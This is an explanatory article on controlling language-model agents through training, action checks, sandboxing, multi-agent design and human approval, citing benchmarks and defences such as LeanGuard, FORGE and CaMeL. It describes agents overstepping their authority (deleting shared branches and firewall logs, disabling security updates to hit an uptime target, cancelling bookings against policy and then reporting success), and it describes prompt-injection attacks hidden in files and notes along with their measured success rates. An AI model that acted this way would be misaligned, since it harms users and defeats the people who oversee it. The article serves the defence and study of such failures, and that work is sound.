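# Controlling the behaviour of language-model agents: instructions, permissions, isolation and the coordination of many agents

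## Language-model agents and the points at which they can be controlled

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the task ends. Companies sell such agents for writing software, answering customers, sorting email and filing expenses. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent that errs may have deleted a file or sent a payment before anyone notices. The people who deploy it therefore have to decide beforehand what it may do and find a way to enforce that decision.

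Agents are useful because they choose their own steps, but this also makes them hard to control. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants, whereas older automation followed a fixed script. A person who hands a task to an agent has not listed the steps and so cannot have approved them.

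### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer types "clean up old branches" into a coding agent. Her project is kept in a repository, which stores files and their history. Her team works in branches, which are parallel versions of the project where each person can try changes without disturbing the others. Some branches exist only on her machine, and others are on a server the team shares. Her request doesn't specify which of these she means or how old a branch has to be.

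The model receives only text, which a piece of software called the harness assembles. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness supplies standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the limits on file and network access, the agent's working folder and, last, the user's message. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should have, from most to least: system, developer, user, assistant. The standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request are commonly called the system prompt.

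The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as a shell command. Here the first output is probably a call that lists the branches. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness executes it, appends the output (say, a hundred names with dates) to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. On the next pass the model might propose a command that deletes every branch on the server whose name fits a certain pattern. The harness runs that too, unless something stops it, and returns the result. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call, perhaps "I removed the old branches", which may be how the programmer first learns of the deletion.

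A simple question takes two or three passes through the loop, and a large change to a program can take dozens of tool calls. Over a long session, the text may exceed what the model can take in at once, and the harness then replaces the older part with a summary. In its documentation, Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request.

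Ordinary software sits between the model's proposal of a tool call and the call's execution. A developer can add an action check there, which is a test by fixed code or another model that the call must pass before it runs. If the check blocks the call, the harness returns the refusal to the model as though it were a result, and the model usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The developer can also cap the number of passes through the agent's loop or the money spent, so that a run cannot continue indefinitely.

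### Four causes of harmful action

The branch example is a real incident that *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to delete old branches, and it listed those on the server, built a pattern and issued a delete command. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

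1. An overeager action is one meant to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised. The deletion above is an example, and so is using a password that the agent happened to find while working on something else.
2. In an honest mistake the agent has misjudged what its action will affect. It treats a branch as its own when a colleague is still working there.
3. Prompt injection is text, in material the agent reads, that somebody has written to redirect it from its user's task. The text may sit in a file, a web page or the output of a tool.
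4. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not then see this in practice, though it evaluated every model for it before release.

All four causes can lead to the same delete command reaching the server, but they call for different preventive measures. Asking the user first would have prevented the overeager deletion, and a label showing who owns each branch might have prevented the mistaken one. Screening what the agent reads helps against injection, while a misaligned model needs different training or has to be kept out of use. Blocking the command works in every case, and Anthropic makes the same point about its own action check.

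The list leaves out the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a companion post on isolation, treats user misuse as a separate category of risk, whether the user is malicious or careless. An obedient agent will delete every branch on a server if a programmer tells it to, even if the programmer doesn't know what the command does. Some failures also fit the four headings badly. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber-security agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require a restart. The agent meets the target as written but defeats its purpose, which could count as either overeagerness or misalignment.

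### Likelihood and blast radius

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. The expected harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it causes.

To illustrate the two parts with invented numbers, suppose the agent can reach 100 branches and has a 2% chance of wrongly deleting all of them each time it tidies the repository.

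| | Chance of failure per run | Branches within reach | Expected loss per run | Worst loss in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 100 | 2 branches | 100 branches |
| Likelihood halved | 1% | 100 | 1 branch | 100 branches |
| Reach halved | 2% | 50 | 1 branch | 50 branches |

Halving either part halves the expected loss, but only the smaller reach changes the last column. Repetition makes the difference more pressing. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over 500 runs that comes to more than 99.99% at the 2% rate and still about 99.3% at the 1% rate. A company that runs agents all day has halved its number of accidents and should still expect to have one. (Independence is itself a simplification, since copies of one model, given the same misleading file, may well fail together.)

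The bound of 50 branches is accurate only if nothing else depends on those branches. If another system builds a public website from one of them, deleting that branch may also take down the website, so the blast radius would be larger than 50 branches. Backups leave the agent's reach unchanged but make what it destroys recoverable.

Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage keeps growing as people give agents more access. It argues that the loss from leaving capable agents unused also grows, so it makes sense to limit the potential damage and deploy them. The six agencies are much more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic sells agents, so its argument should be read with some caution, but both positions depend on somebody having limited what the agent can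 reach.

### Least privilege

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* stated the usual rule for setting that limit: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a privilege is misused. Two of their other rules also apply to agents. The first is to deny access by default and have the designer name the conditions that permit it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something useful, which people notice, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can go unseen. The second is to check every access and rely on remembered approvals only with caution.

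The six agencies apply the same principle to agents, whose privileges, they write, "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs software updates can write anywhere in the file system. An insider without special rights asks it to apply an update and tidy the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs, which its permissions allow. An agent that could write only to the folders that updates change could not have deleted them.

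Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program because nobody knows in advance exactly what the job will require. For example, whether "clean up old branches" requires permission to delete branches on the server depends on what the programmer meant. Standard permissions can also be too coarse. In the documentation for its Agent Development Kit, Google notes that the permissions a user can delegate are often broader than the access an agent needs, and recommends building narrower tools. Instead of a general shell, the programmer's agent might get a single function that deletes a local branch after confirming that the main version already contains its changes.

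### Five points of control

People can intervene in the loop at five places. The first is the model itself, which they can shape through training and instructions. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing to ask. A developer who cannot retrain the model can put a policy in the system prompt. A policy is a set of rules for which actions are allowed and under what conditions, such as never deleting a shared branch without asking. Training and instructions can guide the agent in situations that nobody foresaw in detail. They also need balance, because an agent that stops at every doubt loses most of its usefulness.

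The action check comes next. Fixed code is fast and consistent, and suits plain cases such as allowing all file reads. Other cases take interpretation, such as deciding whether an instruction to "clean up" authorised a particular deletion. Developers have used people for these decisions and, more recently, models, as Anthropic did when it added automated approval to its coding agent, Claude Code. A check's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

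The environment is everything the agent's actions can read or change, and its owner can make it smaller. A sandbox is an isolated setting in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach. An egress control limits where data can go from inside the sandbox. Anthropic isolates each of three products in a different way, depending on what the product needs to reach and who uses it. For the branch task, the owner could give the agent a copy of the repository and no password for the server. The owner also needs to check that each tool is covered. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

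When several agents share a task, the way they are organised is another point of control. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the work among subagents and combines their results. For example, one subagent could list stale branches with read-only access, and another could delete the branches that a person has confirmed, so neither needs all the permissions the task requires. But information about who authorised what can be lost at each handover. Anthropic observes that a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so a task that no user requested looks fully authorised to the subagent.

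The last point of control is the human, who can approve the agent's actions, interrupt them or repair the damage afterwards. People can approve each action separately or a whole plan before work starts. Approving each action gives closer control but wears people out, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Someone has to be watching to interrupt the agent. Repairing damage takes preparation, because a backup that the agent could also delete offers little protection.

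### Probabilistic and enforced controls

Training, instructions, checks by a model and approval by a tired person are probabilistic controls, which make a bad action less likely but still possible. An enforced control removes the agent's ability to take that action. If the agent's credential carries no right to delete on the server, the server rejects a delete command, whichever of the four reasons led the model to write it.

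That guarantee depends on assumptions that its designer should be able to state. The enforcing software must work as intended, every route to the protected resource must pass through it, and the rule must cover the harm in question. If a server forbids an agent from deleting a branch but lets it overwrite the branch's history, the same work can be lost. Fixed code can also give the same answer every time and still fail to enforce a rule. For example, a filter that searches commands for the word "delete" misses any deletion phrased another way. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a narrow focus on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

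An enforced control also cannot distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones. If the programmer does want old branches removed from the shared server, the agent needs the right to delete there, and either she or the model must judge which branches to remove. Most designers therefore combine enforced controls with controls that rely on the model's judgement. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) advocates a hybrid of deterministic controls and defences based on a model's reasoning, and Anthropic recommends designing the environment's limits before steering the model's behaviour. How far designers can rely on each kind of control depends on the task.

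The ten cases below are products, experiments, accidents and official guidance with enough published detail to show how a safeguard worked or why it failed. They were chosen to cover all five points of control and to include both successes and failures.

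## A customer-service agent bound by company policy

An airline's policy sets which tickets staff can refund, when a passenger may cancel and how many bags travel free. An agent doing this work has to follow the same rules while talking to a customer who may be mistaken, insistent or lying. Researchers study this problem with two public test suites, τ-bench (2024) and its successor τ²-bench (2025). Both give the agent a written policy to obey and a database of bookings or orders that it can change.

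### How the tests work

Each task pairs the agent with a simulated customer, another language model following a script. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a script from the retail tests. The customer wants to return a whole order and have the refund sent to a PayPal account, although they paid by credit card. If the agent cites company policy, the customer should call this unacceptable, threaten to complain and resist a transfer to a human. The policy in the agent's system prompt allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has.

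τ²-bench contains 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In telecom the agent also has to talk the customer through steps on the customer's own phone.

When the conversation ends, a scoring program replays the agent's recorded actions on a fresh copy of the database and checks whether the final state is correct. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent gets no credit for good reasoning or manners. This makes scoring easy and repeatable, but it misses some violations. For example, an agent that reads out an order before confirming the customer's identity breaks the retail policy without changing the database. Several of the studies below therefore count policy violations separately from task success.

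### Success in every trial

A company cares more about whether its agent handles a request every time than whether it can handle it at all. The suites measure this consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k repeated trials of a task. If c of n recorded trials succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible k-trial selections that contain only successes. The suites then average these estimates over tasks.

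If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task therefore has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. The company can send the tasks that the second agent fails to a human, but it can't do this for the first agent, whose failures could occur on any task.

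Current models solve many more tasks at least once than they solve every time. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 99.1% of the telecom tasks at least once in three runs but only 74.6% in all three. The best airline result in that paper came from Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller, downloadable model, which solved 90.0% of the tasks at least once and 74.0% in all three runs. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues tested three slightly older frontier models on the retail tasks. The models' single-trial success rates ranged from 82.9% to 88.4%, but they solved only 64.0% to 77.2% of the tasks in all four trials.

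Older models did far worse. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all three runs on 11.4% of the telecom tasks. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 29.6% of the airline tasks in a single trial, but only 8.0% in all five trials. Scores from separate papers can't be ranked against each other, because researchers use different simulated customers and a later release of the airline tasks corrected labelling errors that had lowered scores.

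### Why a policy in the prompt fails silently

The airline suite has a tool that cancels reservations. It checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even when policy forbids cancellation because of the fare, the timing or a flight already taken. The policy exists only as text that the model is supposed to apply before each call. When the model fails to apply it, the tool returns no error, and the agent may tell the customer that the cancellation went through properly.

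Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on the airline tasks were of this kind, with a wrong final database and no tool error in the record. Rerunning the agent would not help a company much, because the company could not tell which runs had failed.

Stronger models make the mistake less often but still make it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed at least one call that broke a coded rule in 43 of 250 airline trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the refund script above, attempted to send the money to PayPal even though the system prompt forbade it. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. A firmer instruction would help little here, because the model has the right rule but the wrong facts. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 solved this task in all 16 trials with a check that read the booking record, and in at most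 one of 16 without it.

### One refund rule as code

The alternative is to put the rule into an action check. A simplified version of the refund rule might look like this:

```
on call return_delivered_order_items(order_id, items, payment):
    order    = database.order(order_id)
    customer = session.verified_customer
    if order.owner != customer or order.status != "delivered":
        deny("This customer has no delivered order with that number.")
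    if payment != order.original_payment
       and payment not in customer.gift_cards:
        deny("Refunds go to the original payment method or to a gift
              card already on the account. Ask the customer which.")
    allow
```

The check runs only when the agent calls the returns tool. It takes the order number and payment method from the call's arguments, then looks up the order's owner, status and original payment method in the company's records. In the PayPal case, the records show that the order was paid for by credit card, so the check denies the call whatever the customer has said. The agent receives the denial message and can then offer the customer an option that the policy allows. When Kamath and colleagues enforced their own version of this rule, the agent declined the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human.

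The designer also has to decide what happens to a call when the check itself breaks, for instance because a record is missing. The checks of Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a software bug does not block customers. LeanGuard, a system described below, denies it. Denying the call is safer for a refund or a deletion, although each missing record then delays a legitimate customer.

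### Languages for writing rules

Several research groups have built general languages for such checks. They differ mainly in how much a rule can take into account.

Like the refund example, an AgentSpec rule has a trigger, predicates to test and an action to take. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, agents built on downloadable models scored 37.8% for conformance to the policy when unguarded and 82.3% with AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to rules that AgentSpec could not express, such as conditions on the data behind a tool. They were promoting a competing system, so their comparison may be biased against AgentSpec.

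Progent applies the principle of least privilege. Its rules specify which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, so a company could allow refunds only below a certain sum. According to *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), Progent also uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to tell whether a change to the rules widens or narrows what the agent may do. Many customer-service rules concern the order of events, which permissions of this sort do little to control.

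Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, handles ordering. A rule can state that before the agent fetches an order's details, a call to identify the customer must have succeeded and must have returned the order's owner. Agent-C enforces the rule while the model is still producing the call:

1. The model generates a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C looks up any records the rules refer to.
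2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the list of earlier calls and asks a solver whether the extended list still satisfies every rule.
3. If it does, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the text of the call and has the model generate another.
4. After a set number of failures it stops trying and gives the model an error message.

With a downloadable model, Agent-C can back up to the point where the call began. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models it has to request a whole new response. Conformance reached 100% for every model tested, up from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, and both models also completed more tasks. Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. If an agent has to close a file it opened, Agent-C can detect at the end that the agent never did, but it can't make the agent close the file by blocking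 calls.

Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, a database query language, in a system called FORGE. It records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with links from each event to those it may have influenced. A rule can follow these links back any number of steps, for example to check whether an approval or a stranger's text (discussed in the next section) could have influenced an action. One of their airline rules denies a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags. They also tested FORGE on a team of agents that looks up drug labels and needs a supervisor's approval for each session. The agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. On the airline tasks, the typical check took less than a millisecond.

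### Policies in a proof language

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. Their LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. A permit marks a type of call as allowed in principle, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition blocks the call outright. The decision combines them as follows:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no rule failed to evaluate)

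Three operators let a rule check whether something held at the previous relevant event, happened at least once, or has held ever since some event. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and expires after use, so a "yes" to one refund can't authorise another. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program making the decision always gives the result required by a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. The proof rules out bugs in that program's logic, but the rules themselves may still not match what the company wanted.

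Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 τ²-bench tasks with five Qwen models ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The policies for all three domains came to 45 rules in 583 lines. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could not reconstruct afterwards whether customers had given their consent. With the guard, no forbidden call ran. LeanGuard is designed to execute only calls that its rules allow, so this result mainly confirms that no call bypassed the software.

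The two versions of the guard stopped 1,702 calls in total, far more than the 33, but many of these calls would have done no damage. The total includes 551 calls that were invalid in the first place, mostly attempts by telecom agents to use tools on the customer's phone. Agents also often repeated a call after a refusal.

The guard's effect on task success depended on how much information the agent received when a call was refused. Success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% when LeanGuard reported only that the call had not run, a statistically significant loss. When the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded rate. Agents given this feedback made 719 blocked calls instead of 983 and more often met the missing condition and completed the action. But the non-significant difference doesn't rule out a loss. Results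 ranged from a gain of 4.4 points for one model to a loss of 6.5 for the largest model, and in a longer test of one model on 100 of the tasks, success fell from 86.5% to 82.2%.

Lean can also search for a permitted version of a blocked call. The search repaired 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong argument, typically in two milliseconds. Of those repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search only on recorded conversations, so nobody yet knows whether agents or customers would benefit.

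### When checks raise task success

Reddy and colleagues found that an agent completed more of the airline tasks when they added four small checks that could only block actions. The checks covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records the agent had not yet read. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with fresh random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it completed in all five trials rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong and fails the task, but if a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can still do something else. Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something.

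Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 calls in an audit, all correctly. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. Removing any of the other checks in the audit slightly raised success. A company therefore needs to audit each check before relying on it.

Success also depends on the domain, as three studies that tested both airline and retail tasks show.

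| Study | Agents | Airline success, without → with checks | Retail success, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (airline) | 29.6% → 42.0% | 62.5% → 57.8% (eight tasks) |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Three frontier models | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| Sankar and colleagues, with feedback | Five Qwen models | 68.8% → 71.2% | 73.9% → 66.0% |

Airline success rose in all three studies, while retail success barely rose or fell. Reddy and colleagues point out that many retail tools in τ²-bench already refuse forbidden calls, so a second check can only introduce errors. One of their checks had a bug that blocked corrected attempts. LeanGuard's retail policy included a rule stricter than the benchmark's, which stopped 158 calls and may explain part of its retail loss. Results also varied by model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on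 the airline tasks under FORGE, even though the average rose by almost seven points.

Some of the gain may come from making the agent think again rather than from the rule itself. *Think Before You Act* tests this with a gate that combines coded checks with a judging model. For GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, the coded checks alone raised success from 50% to 68% in a single run of each task, while objecting once to every change did not raise it. For gpt-oss-120b, these blanket objections helped as much as the full gate. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating their four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well, so the advantage of code over a better prompt is still partly unmeasured.

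### What the guarantee covers

Sankar et al. and Palumbo et al. both claim a guarantee under much the same conditions. Every consequential action must pass through the checker, and the facts the checker receives must be true. FORGE, for example, cannot block a program that opens its own network connection outside the software FORGE monitors. If the conditions hold, an agent cannot carry out an action that the coded policy denies, however badly it reasons. This is an enforced control in the sense of the previous section, and a stronger assurance than any instruction in a prompt.

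Facts taken from conversation are the most doubtful. An order's payment method is in the database, but the only source for a passenger's reason for cancelling is the passenger. FORGE's airline rules extract that reason from the dialogue, so a rule can be applied correctly to a false statement. In the LeanGuard experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. A real company could have the customer press a button instead.

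Much of a policy is also never coded as a rule. LeanGuard enforces only the parts that can be checked on tool calls, so it doesn't stop the agent from giving a customer wrong advice about a refund. Sankar and colleagues used a language model as a judge to check conversations against the full written policy. It flagged 6.5% of conversations with the guard and 9.7% of those without it. Some of the flags on guarded conversations were the judge's errors, and others were for requirements that nobody had coded.

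A call can also obey the policy but be wrong for the customer. If a passenger holds two refundable bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, the agent has broken no company rule. In a sample of 260 proposed changes, *Think Before You Act* found 101 that were incorrect, 42 of which violated none of the conditions drawn from the policy.

### Who writes the rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks by hand. The other groups mostly had a language model draft the rules from the prose policy, which is quicker for a policy hundreds of lines long but can introduce errors. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the model may leave out a clause, invent a rule with no basis in the text, or get a condition wrong. If the policy itself is ambiguous, someone at the company has to decide what it means.

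A coded rule can differ from the written policy in small ways. The refund policy allows a refund to an existing gift card on the customer's account, but the coded condition that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. Another rule or the returns tool may still catch a stranger's card. *Think Before You Act* gives an example from telecom, where the agent should turn on roaming for a customer who is travelling. The drafting model wrote a condition that treated this step as settled if the customer was not travelling, but the step also counted as settled when nobody had asked whether the customer was travelling. The designers fixed this by telling the drafting model not to treat a condition as ruled out if it had never been discussed.

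To catch such errors, Palumbo and colleagues check that each requirement in the prose has at least one rule and that each rule has support in the prose. They can also search the rules for contradictions. Sankar and colleagues had people review and correct the model's draft, but acknowledge that their proofs would not catch a mistake the reviewers missed.

Zhang and colleagues go further with ActGov, which they built to defend against prompt injection, not for customer service. A model proposes rules, and a solver searches for any case where the rules allow something that a list of safety statements forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules and the solver checks them again. Administrators review the final rules before anyone uses them. The solver can search every case that the system's fixed categories describe, which no human reviewer could do, but it tests only the safety statements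 that people wrote down. While the agent runs, a language model still sorts some information into those categories, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source.

The resulting rules were safe but restrictive. On AgentDyn, a test with open-ended tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded against one agent fell from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed also fell, from 76.7% to 60.0%. When the rules were developed with less training data, fewer rounds of revision and no human review, the completion rate for ordinary tasks ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%, depending on which model had drafted them. Rules developed on a different test suite stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent then completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks. A company that gives its agent new kinds of work would therefore have to revise the rules or accept that they will block much of that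 work.

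## An assistant that reads messages from strangers

Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. The title is in the notes." The assistant has to read the notes to find the title, but somebody else wrote them, and the user has not given that person any say in what the assistant does. If the notes also contain instructions, the assistant should not follow them.

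The coded checks of the previous section help less here, because they compared each call with the company's own records, and the notes are the only record of what Bob wanted. Willison (2025), the software developer who named prompt injection, traces the difficulty to how a language model takes its input in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The user's request and the stranger's text reach the model as one sequence, and nobody knows a reliable way to make it obey the request and only read the stranger's text. Developers can train the model to distinguish the two as well as possible, or build the assistant so that the model choosing the actions never sees the notes.

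### How AgentDojo measures the problem

Most of the results below come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases set in a bank, a Slack workplace chat, a travel service and an office workspace. As *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains, each security case pairs a user's task with a goal that an attacker has planted in the material the agent will read. A scoring program then checks the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

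This gives three measures: the share of ordinary tasks completed, the share completed while an attack is present, and the share of attacks that succeed. They need to be read together because an agent that does nothing stops every attack but completes no tasks. The AgentDojo paper describes its attacks as relatively simple, so an attack success rate of zero means only that no attack in the collection worked.

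### Training a model to rank its instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's input, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool output. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues introduced the idea at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), and OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system and the user. The meeting notes reach the assistant through a tool call, so they have the lowest rank.

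Wallace and colleagues built two kinds of training example. In the first, the instructions agree. They split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks, and the model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request. In the second, the instructions conflict, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict. The right behaviour for the email assistant would therefore be to respond to notes containing a stray instruction as it would to the same notes without it.

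The trained model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also resisted injections through tools better, even though its training had not covered them. Training worked much better than stating the hierarchy in a system prompt. After training, however, the model refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

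OpenAI's more recent work states the ranking as a rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the instructions at rank i allow, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the assistant's system prompt restricts attachments to people inside the company, and the user narrows this to sending Bob one document. The assistant ignores an instruction in the notes to send the file outside the company, because it conflicts with the system prompt. But read literally, the rule removes only instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones, so the assistant would follow any other request in the notes. A developer therefore has to state the limits explicitly or, as Wallace and colleagues did, train the model to disregard all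 instructions in tool output.

To train the model, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks with a high-ranked instruction, such as keeping a number secret, and a gap for a lower-ranked message. During training, a second model fills the gap. It drafts a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the score, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message, and a short program grades the answer. They used programs because a model acting as judge can be fooled into rewarding bad answers. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, so that refusing everything would not score well.

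The training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Robustness to attacks written by people rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so almost 12% of those attacks still succeeded. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the model's win rate in comparisons of chat quality against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences also fell.

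Models that anyone can download are less reliable when instructions conflict. On one benchmark cited in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. Training can help them too. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), training cut the success rate of attacks on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 4.24% to 0.91% on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers brought the rate to zero. However, the original model completed only a quarter of its assigned tasks under attack, so some attacks may have failed because the model lacked the skill to carry them out.

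A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, and 1.9% of the attacks succeeded. On *AgentDyn* (2026), whose tasks are more open-ended, it completed 53.4% of tasks, and attacks succeeded more than four times as often.

### Why repeated attempts matter

The security company Gray Swan runs a harder injection test, in which an attacker can adapt each attempt to what has failed before. Anthropic says that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a predecessor of Opus 5.5, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

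By the earlier formula for repeated runs, 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have about a 9.5% chance of at least one success. The measured figure is somewhat lower. The 0.1% is rounded, and attempts on one target are not independent, since a target that resists the first attempt may resist them all. Even a 0.1% success rate per message is a serious risk for an assistant that anyone can message. A stranger can also write once to each of 10,000 assistants, and at that rate should expect about ten successes.

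A filter that looks for suspicious text doesn't remove this problem. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers search for the remaining 1%. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have beaten many published filters.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the notes are read

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that moves the protection out of the model and into the software around it. CaMeL builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model plans and can use tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL adds a record of where each piece of data came from.

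For Bob's document, the planning model might write this program:

```
notes    = read_file("last meeting notes")
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = find_document(title)
address  = look_up_contact("Bob")
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL would handle the request as follows. The account draws on Willison's explanation and on *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system.

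1. The planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the notes and stores them under the name `notes`.
3. The reading model receives the notes with the question about the title. It has no tools, so it can only return an answer, which the interpreter stores as `title`.
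4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels. `title` and `document` therefore carry a mark showing that they depend on the notes, but `address` depends only on the user's request and contact list.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, which here is a small Python function that examines the labels. The policy might require that the address come from a trusted source and that its owner already have permission to read the document. If either condition fails, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

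If the user had said that Bob's address was also in the notes, `address` would have carried the same mark as `title`, and this policy would have held the email until the user had looked at the address. The original two-model design kept the notes away from the planning model but had no such check, so it would have used whatever address the reading model returned.

Dividing the work may also improve privacy. Extracting a title is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's computer could do the reading. The company that hosts the planning model would then never receive the notes.

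### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL provides what security engineers call control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses this term to mean that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, such as "if there is no such document, tell the user". The notes can affect which branch runs, but they cannot add a call that the plan does not contain. This holds even if the notes completely mislead the reading model, and, unlike a filter, it does not depend on recognising an attack.

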